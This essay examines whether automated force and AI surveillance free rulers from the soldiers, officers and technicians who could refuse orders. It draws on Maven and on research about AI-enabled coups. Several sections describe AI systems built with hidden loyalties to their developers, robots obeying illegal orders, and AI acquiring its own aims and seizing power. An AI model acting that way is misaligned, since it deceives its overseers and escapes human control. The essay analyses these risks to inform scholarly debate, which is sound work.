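# Does automating coercion remove intermediaries or move them?

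## Why force needs people, and which people an automated force needs

Automated coercion is a state's use or threat of force, with machines doing work that soldiers, police or their analysts used to do. The US military already uses a software platform, the Maven Smart System, to pool surveillance data and help staff find, choose and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

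A ruler, meaning the person or small group at the top who commands the force, has always needed other people to carry out arrests and shootings. Those people could bargain, stall or refuse. An intermediary is anyone whose action or consent is needed to turn the ruler's order into force. If machines replace the soldiers, the ruler may no longer need intermediaries, or may come to depend on new ones, the programmers, contractors, analysts and mechanics who keep the machines working.

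### The ruler's problem with his own army

Economists would call the ruler's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal wants an agent to do a job, but can neither watch all of the work nor count on the agent to want the same things. Repression fits the description well. A leader who faces mass dissent cannot repress alone, as *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé, 2019) points out, and the agents he relies on can shirk the order.

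A ruler can pay, frighten or persuade the people who use force for him. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) uses game theory to analyse a difficulty with payment. Once a leader has won, he is tempted not to honour costly debts to the people who helped him win. Supporters can foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can hold to his word will recruit only limited support. In Myerson's model, the leader does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because giving them the means to punish him secures their loyalty. A ruler who relies on fear needs people to frighten the others, and he must then secure the obedience of those people too. On persuasion, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik, 2012) quotes David Hume's remark of 1741 that an emperor might drive his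 subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

The trouble with watching is easiest to see in a small model by Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*. The ruler hands a security chief a budget B. The chief spends S of it on protecting the regime and pockets the rest, and the ruler cannot see the split. The regime survives with probability αS, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how competent the service is. If the regime falls, the chief loses a fraction γ of what he took and keeps the remainder, perhaps because it is abroad. His best choice is

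S* = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero where that comes out negative.

Even a chief who would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) spends only half the budget on security, because if he kept none of it he would have nothing to protect. With γ at 0.8, a fully competent service and a budget of 0.5, he spends 0.125, a quarter of what he received. With γ at 0.5, he spends nothing at any budget the model allows. The model concerns embezzlement, and nobody in it refuses an order. But γ is still relevant to the rest of the subject, since a software firm with customers in twenty countries has much less to lose if one ruler falls than a general with an estate outside the capital.

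Dragu and Gieczewski add that rulers seldom need their full coercive force, so they seldom find out how good it is. If it fails when they need it, they will probably lose power before they can punish anyone.

A ruler has more to fear from armed men turning on him than from their theft or idleness. Police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, Svolik writes, but they lack the numbers, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands. Only soldiers can do that, and the resources they need to suppress the opposition also enable them to turn on the regime. Tunisia's presidents chose to keep the army small, underequipped and out of politics. This protected them from the army but left Zine El Abidine Ben Ali without enough force when the uprising that began in 2010 overwhelmed his police. Egypt's rulers relied on their army and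 gave it privileges in return.

### What an officer corps is, and what it can do with its position

*The Profession of Arms* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described the officer corps as a profession with expertise, responsibility to society, and what he called corporateness, a sense of being a group apart. The expertise is in "the management of violence", which covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning what it does, and directing it in operation. Officers mostly direct the people who apply force rather than apply it themselves. Corporateness has a practical side too, because the profession has a large say in who enters it, who advances and who must leave.

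A ruler cannot give orders to ten thousand soldiers one at a time, so he needs officers to pass them on. He also needs officers because they can influence what soldiers expect each other to do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the researcher Tom Davidson summarises a thesis from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that when control of the state is in doubt, military personnel mostly want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Officers are well placed to create or break such an expectation because they know one another, meet, and speak for their units.

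An intermediary in this position can block or broker. Blocking means stopping an order from being carried out, openly or covertly. Tunisia's army chief of staff blocked openly when he defied Ben Ali, and East Germany's local secret police offices did it covertly in 1989 when they ignored an instruction to begin mass arrests. Brokering means trading cooperation for money, policy or position. Svolik suggests that the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian militaries are a modern counterpart of the bounties that Roman emperors gave their guards. Brokering usually ends with the order carried out, so a population gains nothing from an intermediary who could refuse but makes a deal every time.

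Some intermediaries are also intermediate principals, meaning that they have their own aims and enough control over the force to pursue them. Fulgencio Batista, Cuba's army chief of staff, was one in 1936. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a bigger role in rural schools, Batista asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup otherwise. Most mechanics and most majors are intermediaries but not intermediate principals.

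Officers had lost part of their monopoly on military work well before anyone automated a targeting cell. Swain and Pierce recount how nuclear weapons shifted the leading work on strategy from officers to civilian economists, game theorists and systems analysts. They also describe how private security companies have, since 2001, taken over many tasks that uniformed forces used to perform. Ritter and Tertytchnaya (2025) observe in *Functionaries of Repression* that authoritarian regimes also delegate repression to actors both inside and outside the security apparatus.

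### One order through two forces

Suppose the ruler wants demonstrators cleared from the central square of the capital, by gunfire if they will not leave.

When a conventional force suppresses a protest, police officers and informers first report who is organising it and where the crowd is thickest. Intelligence staff turn the reports into arrest lists, and a commander decides which streets to close and whom to seize. The garrison commander orders his units out, company officers assemble them, and drivers take them to the protest. There a junior officer gives the command to fire, and soldiers fire into the crowd or aim over it. Mechanics and supply clerks keep the trucks and rifles in use. If the crowd moves or builds barricades, officers revise the plan and sergeants explain it to the troops. An officer has to act at almost every stage, and nearly all the officers belong to one hierarchy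 and share its loyalties and grudges.

No public account describes an automated force doing all of this in a capital city. Maven is the closest example of the early steps, but it is used in foreign wars, and people still crew many of the weapons at the end of the process. The later steps are hypothetical, with ground robots and armed drones replacing the infantry.

Data collection comes first here too. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 for US Central Command alone, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. In the capital, the sources would be street cameras, drones and phone records. Engineers have to connect each source and keep it connected, and whoever holds the data has to grant access.

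The next step is choosing targets. In Maven, computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and human analysts review and validate the labels. These analysts belong to a targeting cell, the staff who turn data and machine recommendations into approved targets. In the square, the software would match faces to a list and the analyst would confirm the match.

The platform ranks the units that could carry out a strike, and a user chooses which one to send after comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. If the units are robots, the user releases them and they drive themselves. From then on, the operation depends on the contractor's staff who keep the network and servers running.

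Someone in the cell or above it approves the shot at the moment of firing. If the ruler has dispensed with that approval, the last human decisions were made earlier, by the commander who set the rules for opening fire and the developer who wrote them into the software. They gave their consent when they did that work, so they cannot refuse today's order, whereas the ruler needs a soldier's consent at the time of firing.

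Machines that have been out all day need charged batteries, new motors and ammunition, so a maintenance crew must service them before they go out again. Someone must also change the software when conditions change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports from interviews that soldiers who worked with Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted and went to the developers, who improved it. Demonstrators who put on masks or carry umbrellas would create similar work. Once a developer has written the fix, an update authority, meaning whoever can approve, sign, send or withhold changes to a deployed system's software, must let it through.

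Automated force needs far fewer people at the steps where conventional force needs the most. Probasco reports that in exercises, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had used more than 2,000. The comparison covers only targeting. It also leaves out the employees of the software and AI companies that supported those 20 people, of which there were at least 21 and possibly as many as 70.

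### Five groups and what each controls

The people an automated force depends on make up its technical layer. They fall into five groups according to what each group can do to the system.

| Group | What it controls | What refusal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting cells | Starting: they approve the target that sets the machines in motion | Rejecting or sitting on recommendations |
| Contractors | Running: they host the platform, license it and keep data flowing through it | Suspending service, or attaching conditions to it |
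| Update authorities | Stopping: they can send a change that disables the system, or withhold one it needs | Declining to sign, or signing a shutdown |
| Maintenance crews | Repairing: they return worn and damaged machines to use | Slow work, missing parts, machines declared unfit |
| Developers | Changing: they write the software and train the models | Leaving a fault unfixed, or resigning |

In real programmes, these groups overlap. More than one group can stop the work, in particular, since a contractor can also switch off a server and a targeting cell can refuse further approvals. One firm may hold several of these powers at once, or hold power over another group. During Maven's development, the contractor ECS Federal brought AI companies into the project and at times removed them, so it might have replaced a developer who objected without involving a general.

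Members of the technical layer can bargain over policy as well as block it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, whose AI model Claude had powered Maven's language functions, refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In principle, a contractor could also become an intermediate principal, but it would need purposes of its own and the ability to direct the machines towards them, not just the ability to switch them off.

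A group's power also depends on how its work is arranged. If twenty analysts must all approve an order, a single objector can hold it up. But if the analysts are interchangeable and any one of them can put the order through, the ruler only needs to find one who is willing.

### Two orders, three days and a year

Suppose the ruler gives two orders. The first is for a three-day crackdown on demonstrators in the capital, like the one just described. The second is for a year of repression across the country, in which the state watches, detains and harasses opponents so that no such crowd forms again.

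Scholars of authoritarian rule already distinguish two kinds of coercion. An essay on the fall of Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych, published by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the post-Soviet region, separates high-intensity coercion, such as the shooting of crowds in Mexico City in 1968 and around Tiananmen Square in 1989, from low-intensity coercion. The low-intensity kind looks more like what *Preventive Repression* (2018) describes as the main way authoritarian leaders hold on to power, which is routine work by specialised security agencies to keep opponents from organising. A crackdown needs a limited number of people to do something terrible in public, while this routine work needs a great many people to do something less conspicuous every working day.

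In an automated force, refusals differ more sharply in time to effect, which is how long a refusal takes to reduce what the force can do. If the machines need a targeting cell's approval and the cell stops giving it, the force is weakened within minutes, whether the order is for a three-day crackdown or lasts a year. A developer's refusal takes much longer to have an effect. Maven's developers worked with the army in 90-day cycles of building, testing and release. If such a team went on strike on the morning of the crackdown, the crackdown would be over 87 days before the next version was due. If the strike lasted the year, the ruler would lose about four rounds of changes, while his opponents kept learning how to fool the old software.

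Repair falls in between, because a refusal to do it weakens the force gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the working machines break down each day and the maintenance crews have stopped mending them. After three days 94 per cent still work, and demonstrators in the square would hardly notice the difference. After 30 days 55 per cent work, and after 90 days 16 per cent. The crews' refusal would also weaken a crackdown lasting only a few days if losses were heavier, or if somebody had to change the machines' batteries by hand every few hours.

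The technical layer is not simply stronger against the longer order, because a year also gives the ruler time to find out who is refusing and to hire, threaten or train replacements. Leverage depends on how much of the order falls between the moment a refusal takes effect and the moment a substitute is in place. In the crackdown, almost nobody can be replaced in time, so the few people whose refusal works within hours have enormous leverage and everyone else has practically none. Over the year, many more people have some leverage, but most of them can lose it.

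### What would count as elimination or relocation

The boldest claim about automation is that it ends a ruler's dependence on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators rely on others today, but that advanced AI would make it technologically feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to one person. It adds that this would take AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

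A ruler has eliminated his intermediaries for an order when it would be carried out even if everyone below him withheld consent for as long as the order lasted. Replacing every soldier with a robot would not be enough if a cell still had to approve the targets. But the ruler could employ a thousand technicians during a crackdown and still have eliminated his intermediaries for that order, if none of the technicians' refusals could take effect before the crackdown ended.

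Relocation has a precedent in civil administration. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large public agencies in which the officials who used to exercise discretion over individual clients had vanished in some fields, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. These agencies did not use armed force, so the comparison only helps define relocation. Relocation means that soldiers and officers can no longer block an order, but someone in the technical layer can do so in time to matter and before the ruler replaces them. It is not enough that technicians exist or that they once built the system.

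A result is mixed if the answer changes with the order or with the step. The ruler might need nobody's consent for three days but many people's consent for a year. He might have robots in the square but still depend on ordinary police in the provinces. Or the power to block might disappear while some power to broker survives. For example, a contractor might be unable to stop this year's repression but could still make next year's upgrade expensive.

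## The view that automation removes the people who could refuse

Rulers have fallen because the people under them would not carry out an order. The argument is that machines do not refuse orders, so a ruler with enough of them would no longer face that danger. An early version dealt only with the soldier who pulls the trigger. Later versions added the agents who watch the population, and eventually the officials, engineers and workers behind them.

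### The soldier and the informer

When Human Rights Watch released its report *Losing Humanity* (2012), it called on governments to pre-emptively ban fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It objected partly that they would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". Fear of being tried for shooting unarmed people is a legal check on a soldier, while pity and the thought that his cousin may be in the crowd are non-legal ones. Where a dictator controls the courts, civilians may have only the non-legal checks to protect them.

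*Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, applies the objection to demonstrations. It argues that using force lawfully under the rights to life and peaceful assembly requires human judgment and emotion, which a machine could not accurately approximate.

Even a crude machine, such as a gun wired to a motion sensor, removes the soldier who might refuse to fire because a relative is in the crowd. But it replaces a person only at the last step of the operation, and an officer must still decide to put the gun there. Soldiers have also often fired on crowds, as in Mexico City in 1968, so the machine would remove a check that works only some of the time.

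Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright made a similar case about surveillance in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They start with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had almost 100,000 employees in 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. The regime had to win and keep the loyalty of thousands of trained agents, and most dictatorships cannot build a force that large. North Korea has one security employee or informant for every 40 citizens, but Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090 and Hissène Habré's Chad one for every 10,000. A government can now buy surveillance technology and train "a small group of officials" to use it.

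A smaller staff is cheaper and leaves fewer people who can hold up an order. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also describe a less direct effect. A regime that can pick out its opponents needs less indiscriminate repression, which can provoke public backlash and elite defections. The ruler then avoids refusals partly by giving fewer orders that people would want to refuse. He can also use the new tools to watch his own officials.

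The three political scientists found that dictatorships that step up digital repression also tend to step up torture and the killing of opponents, and they conclude that leaders do not replace the old methods with the new. People still have to arrest the dissidents that software identifies, so automation does not remove everyone who could refuse. The researchers also found that dictatorships that survived from 2000 to 2017 had used more digital repression, on average, than the 37 that collapsed. But a rich and well-organised regime may both last longer and buy more software, so the difference does not prove that the software kept anyone in power.

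### A workforce loyal to one person

In the Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to everyone a ruler relies on. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and public administration, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They mainly worry that somebody will use such AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. But a leader who already holds power could also use it to do without the people who keep him there, including his closest allies.

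Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A ruler needs other people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. This is true today.
2. AI systems will be able to do those people's work, including the physical work of soldiers. This needs AI and robots far more capable than today's.
3. Governments will hand the work over to the machines, at least in the armed forces. They can already automate parts of it, but handing over all of it depends on premise 2.
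4. The machines will obey one person. Simple machines already obey whoever operates them. A machine that works without an operator, and still does what one distant person wants in a confused situation, needs more capable AI.
5. That person needs only part of the armed forces to win. This depends on how people behave in a crisis and has little to do with the state of AI.
6. AI will also take over from the people who build and maintain the machines. To do so completely, it would have to be more capable than today's, and the repairs would need better robots.

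If all six hold, the ruler can use force, and go on using it, without anyone's consent.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the Forethought report supports by calculating how much labour AI could supply. It estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies (10²³/10¹⁷ to 10²³/10¹³). Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800.

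The calculation suggests that a shortage of chips would not save anyone's job, but it does not show that anyone will write software that uses each operation as well as a brain does. When the report appeared in April 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might overtake human experts within five or ten years. But the report also cites a 2023 survey in which the experts' median date ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the goal. For physical work, it gives only a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. According to the report, robots that match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

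Forethought expects armies to be cautious about the third premise but to automate anyway, because a country that keeps its human soldiers may fall behind a rival that replaces them.

The report does not expect obedience to one person, the fourth premise, by default. It predicts pressure to make military AI follow the law and explains how that pressure might fail. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey his illegal orders. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves a human operator responsible for legality. If an army removed the operator and kept the design, nobody would check whether orders were legal. Davidson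 told AXRP that he could not be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

A government could build refusal into the machines instead. To reduce the risk of coups, Forethought would want military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal, although it concedes that people may not trust AI with that judgment. Whoever wrote the machines' rules would then have some power over future orders. The machines might also have aims that nobody intended. In that case, Forethought suggests, a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. The ruler would have replaced his human intermediaries with AI systems that had their own aims.

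The fifth premise has the best historical support. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But these figures apply only to seizing power, and ten soldiers could not have policed Ghana for a year afterwards.

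### Where this leaves the developers

Forethought thinks technical people could still hold power. It names the leaders of AI projects, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage a coup. They could keep the most capable systems to themselves, which Forethought calls exclusive access. People who build an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it serves them while appearing to serve the state.

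The host of AXRP asked Davidson whether arms manufacturers had ever used their own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case and offered two reasons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and the army trains those soldiers and instills their commitment to the law. The several manufacturers would also all have to collude. AI could change both conditions, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one to three companies might end up with all the most powerful AI.

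Ordinary engineers fare worse in this account than their employers. Many researchers have access to their company's best models because they need it for their work. Once AI can do the research, the company could replace them, leaving perhaps only a few senior people with access to the most advanced systems. Engineers who might have refused, or warned the newspapers, would no longer work there.

Whether automation eliminates a ruler's intermediaries therefore depends on who the ruler is. A head of state who gets all his robots from one dominant AI company depends on its chief executive instead of thousands of soldiers, and the chief executive may well be an intermediate principal. The ruler has no intermediaries only if the head of state also controls the AI project or the chief executive becomes the ruler. Consistent with this reading, Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from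 several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would, in effect, deliberately restore intermediaries.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

A ruler needs the rest of the population as well as soldiers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because dissatisfaction had spread through so much of society. The soldiers could hold the buildings, but the country would not function unless other people cooperated. He says a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people too. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working for the same reason.

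Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Even the worst states of the past relied on people, which gave those people some influence and eventually brought down states that failed to meet basic needs. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

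Governments that draw their revenue from natural resources such as oil often become less accountable to the public, and Forethought expects AI revenue to have a similar effect. Oil is only a partial precedent because oil states still hire people as police and soldiers. Most citizens are not intermediaries, since a ruler does not need their consent to have people shot. But a ruler who depends on their taxes loses money when he shoots them or when they strike, and he would lose much less if machines produced the revenue.

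Unlike the Forethought report, *Gradual Disempowerment* does not assume a plotter. Companies and governments replace people with machines because the machines are more competitive, and competitors displace any that hold out. This makes the third premise more plausible, since no ruler has to want a robot army for its own sake. It supports the conclusion less, because Kulveit and colleagues think that a great deal of power may pass to the AI systems themselves. These would be too fast and complex for people to oversee, so a ruler would hardly be in command of them.

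Their scenario also assumes a long run of uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share, whether openly or not. If progress stalled when AI was good at paperwork but poor at mending engines, the state would need fewer clerks but as many mechanics as before.

### "Someone must still maintain it"

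The obvious objection is that people will still have to repair robots and update software. The most ambitious answer is the sixth premise, that AI will do that work too. A defender of the view can also rely on a weaker claim, that any human technicians who remain will be few, replaceable and far from the violence, and that the ruler will not need them on the day he orders it.

Needing fewer people helps a ruler because he can rely on the small minority who are willing. Suppose nine out of ten people in any job would refuse to help shoot demonstrators. A general who has 20,000 soldiers and needs 5,000 will find only 2,000 who are willing. A contractor that has 200 technicians and needs ten will find twenty. This works only if any ten technicians can do the job. If it required ten particular technicians, at least one would almost certainly refuse.

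Some evidence suggests that rulers can replace suppliers, at least of surveillance tools. According to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, the Ugandan government reportedly used technology from the Chinese firm Huawei to get into its opponents' accounts, and Israeli and Italian firms had also sold it surveillance software. A government with several vendors can lose one and continue its surveillance. Changing suppliers would be harder for a fleet of armed robots that runs on one company's network than for spyware.

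Distance matters because the checks that Human Rights Watch had in mind depend on a soldier seeing the person he is about to shoot. A mechanic who changes a battery in a depot doesn't have to decide whether to kill anyone, and neither does a programmer who fixes how the cameras handle rain. The programmer's fix is also as useful for finding lost children as for finding demonstrators. Probably fewer people would refuse such work, but people who hold this view mostly assume this, and only the record of actual refusals by officers and technicians can confirm it.

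The most persuasive part of the reply is that the technicians are absent on the day of the crackdown. In Davidson's story on AXRP, the United States rushes AI into its armed forces because of tension with China, and the machines obey the commander-in-chief because military equipment has always followed orders. The president ignores the limits on his power only later, and when protesters come, he orders the drones to clear them away. By then the technicians who developed the machines have finished their work, for a purpose many of them probably supported. Their absence helps the ruler much less over a year of repression than in a three-day crackdown.

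### The facts on which the view depends

For the short crackdown, the view requires machines that can clear a square and that obey the ruler even when his order is illegal. Any staff who still approve targets must approve whatever the machines recommend, or the ruler must be able to do without them. The view also requires that nobody outside his control can stop the machines before the three days are up. Obedient robots would not be enough if a foreign supplier could shut down the network in an hour.

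To last a year, the ruler must also replace technicians who refuse before the machines wear out and before his opponents learn to fool the software. He must be able to compel his suppliers or find others, and the technicians he keeps must be more willing to go along than soldiers were. If any of these conditions isn't met, AI would have to do the technicians' work itself, including repairs, without acquiring aims of its own.

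## The view that intermediaries stay or move

People who doubt that machines will free a ruler from his subordinates make three claims and often conflate them. Some say that police and soldiers will still do the enforcing, however much machines can monitor. Others say that discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, passes from the officer on the street to the people who design and tune the software. Still others warn that whoever gains control this way will use it for themselves, creating a new private power that doesn't protect the public any better. Each claim needs its own evidence, and they can't all be fully true of the same police or military force.

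### Seeing is not enforcing

Lian (2026) accepts in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers of surveillance, but argues that they still need people to enforce their orders. After a camera finds a dissident, someone has to detain him. The henchmen who do this can shirk, defect or disobey, as they could before there were cameras.

Iran is a recent example. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the hijab dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, women kept defying the code in public, and the cameras did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026, when protests reached all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.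 Foreign militiamen are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. Whatever the regime's reasons for using them, it dealt with the risk that its forces would refuse to shoot by choosing different people, with little use of machines.

Iran's enforcers have also gained power since then. *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) argues that the war with the United States and Israel turned the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps from the regime's chief coercive tool into "the regime itself". If so, the Guard is one of the clearest examples of an intermediate principal, and it is a traditional armed service.

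The same pattern appears across many countries. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), a working paper from the same team as *The Digital Dictators*, presents evidence that digital repression and torture go together. Using measures from the Digital Society Project dataset, it finds that regimes that rely more on digital repression also rely more on imprisonment and face a lower risk of protest. If software had replaced jailers, the regimes that used more of it should have relied less on imprisonment.

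The result supports the claim less strongly than it first appears. Frantz and her co-authors define digital repression broadly enough to include Internet shutdowns and smear campaigns on social media, so the finding is not specifically about AI. A regime that feels threatened may also buy software and torture more people for the same reason, without either causing the other. And the finding concerns how much repression there is, not how many people it takes. Frantz and her colleagues lean towards the view that it takes fewer, since they think, as in their essay, that a dictatorship no longer needs a Stasi to watch its population. On their account, a dictatorship can do without informers but still needs jailers. They are also more cautious in the working paper than in their magazine essay about whether digital repression helps dictatorships last longer. The link is small and statistically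 insignificant once they follow regimes over the fairly short run of years available.

Much of China's surveillance still depends on people. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, describe how the state has added digital tools over decades to a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party cadres, community police stations and surveillance operatives. Recorded incidents of dissent have still kept rising. But Carrozza and colleagues worry more about countries that never built such a network, because their governments can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. Rulers there never managed to recruit enough informers, so the software does work that nobody was doing before, rather than replacing informers who could have refused.

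A harder objection to this claim is that enforcers may keep their jobs but lose their freedom to refuse. Officials can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI is making officials easier to monitor. It can merge and analyse records on them that used to sit in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can find and punish the disloyal at scale. Dragu and Gieczewski's model of the security chief shows how much this might matter. The chief embezzles at least half the budget because the ruler cannot see how he splits it. A ruler who could see the accounts could demand that he spend all of it on security.

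The ruler would still need someone to arrest the chief if he ignored the demand. Surveillance works less well against the commander of the capital's garrison than against a clerk, because any policeman can remove a clerk, but only other armed men can remove the commander, and they have to be willing. Officials can also fight the surveillance itself. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases to catch officials who embezzled money or favoured their relatives, and it flagged 8,700 people. Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. This is one case, and it concerned corruption, not disobedience.

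All of these examples involve machines that watch, sort or censor. They are good evidence that a ruler who replaces his informers has not also replaced his police. They are much weaker evidence about the robots in the hypothetical crackdown, because a robot that can clear a square would cover the last mile that Lian has in mind. Someone who accepts this evidence could still believe Forethought's argument about what far more capable machines would do.

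### Who sets the threshold

Bovens and Zouridis found that in some large civil agencies, system designers had taken over the discretion that officials used to exercise over individual clients. For example, a clerk at a counter might overlook a deadline that an applicant missed by a day. If the software rejects late applications, the clerk cannot make that exception, and whoever wrote the deadline into the software has decided thousands of cases in advance.

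Software used to find enemies of the state requires a similar choice. It gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. With a lower threshold, the state catches more of its real opponents but also harasses more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that AI moves the uncertainty into models, thresholds, official filings and security reviews rather than removing it.

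In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and non-threats. It will correctly flag about ten people and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000. The police get a list of roughly 10,010 names, and about one in a thousand is someone they want.

Somebody has to deal with the list. If an analyst needs half an hour for each name, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 125 analysts. Checking by hand limits wrongful arrests, but, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, alerts then pile up and the state loses the speed that made AI attractive. The ruler could instead arrest everybody on the list without checking, or choose a stricter setting. If the stricter setting wrongly flags one person in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, but finds only seven of the ten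 threats, the police still have about 1,000 innocent people to investigate, and three opponents remain at large.

No setting is correct in itself, because the right one depends on how much the ruler minds each kind of mistake. Write p for the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, M for the cost to the ruler of missing a real threat, and W for the cost of arresting an innocent person. If his only options are to arrest the person or leave him alone, he does better to arrest when

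p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W/(W + M).

On the list of 10,010 names, p is about one in a thousand, so arresting everyone on it makes sense only to a ruler who thinks missing one opponent is about a thousand times worse than jailing one innocent person. Software can estimate p, but a person has to supply W and M or pick a threshold that implies them. Such choices become more common as prediction takes less work. When each estimate took a detective a week, the police made few of them, and the detective used his own judgment each time. A system that scores a million people overnight leaves a million cases to decide, and in practice one threshold is applied to all of them, which gives whoever sets it more discretion than any detective had.

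Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that the dilemma will survive any improvement in AI and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. A second check that was also 99 per cent accurate, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 while keeping nearly all ten real threats. Two officers could go through that list in a few days. In practice, the second system would probably use the same phone records and camera footage as the first and repeat many of its mistakes. People who know what the system looks for also switch to coded language or leave their phones at home, which makes older data a poor guide. How far better AI would help depends mostly on whether the state can find evidence that its opponents can't easily hide or fake.

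The problem matters much less in a crackdown. Suppose 20,000 people are in the square and half of them are demonstrators. At the same 99 per cent accuracy, a system picks out 9,900 demonstrators and wrongly flags 100 bystanders. A ruler prepared to fire on the whole crowd doesn't need to tell demonstrators from bystanders. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is fairly reliable at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. Calibration is mainly a problem for the year of repression, when the state looks for opponents who have not yet done anything visible.

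### Designers, local officials and the centre

Somebody must set the threshold, but a ruler who understands the choice can make it himself, or have his own officials supervise it, instead of leaving it to a programmer. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The platforms must file details of these systems in a national registry and update the filings when the systems change, and a major update can trigger a security review. These rules cover apps, not police databases or weapons, but they show that an authoritarian state can take an interest in settings as well as results. They also give the ruler another set of intermediaries, the people who read the filings.

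The officials who use a system may keep more discretion than its designers intended. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a green, yellow or red health code on their phones, and the colour could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors who feared for their money planned to travel there to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. The system's designers had built it to contain a disease, but whoever had permission to change a record could also use it to stop these depositors from travelling.

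Beijing judges local officials partly on whether they prevent protests, so the officials in Henan may have been protecting their careers. For the same reason, local officials hold back alerts when leaders demand calm and send more when leaders demand vigilance. The companies that sell the software may also overstate its reliability. A ruler in such a system receives precise-looking numbers from people who all have reasons to adjust them, and he may not know what error rate he has accepted.

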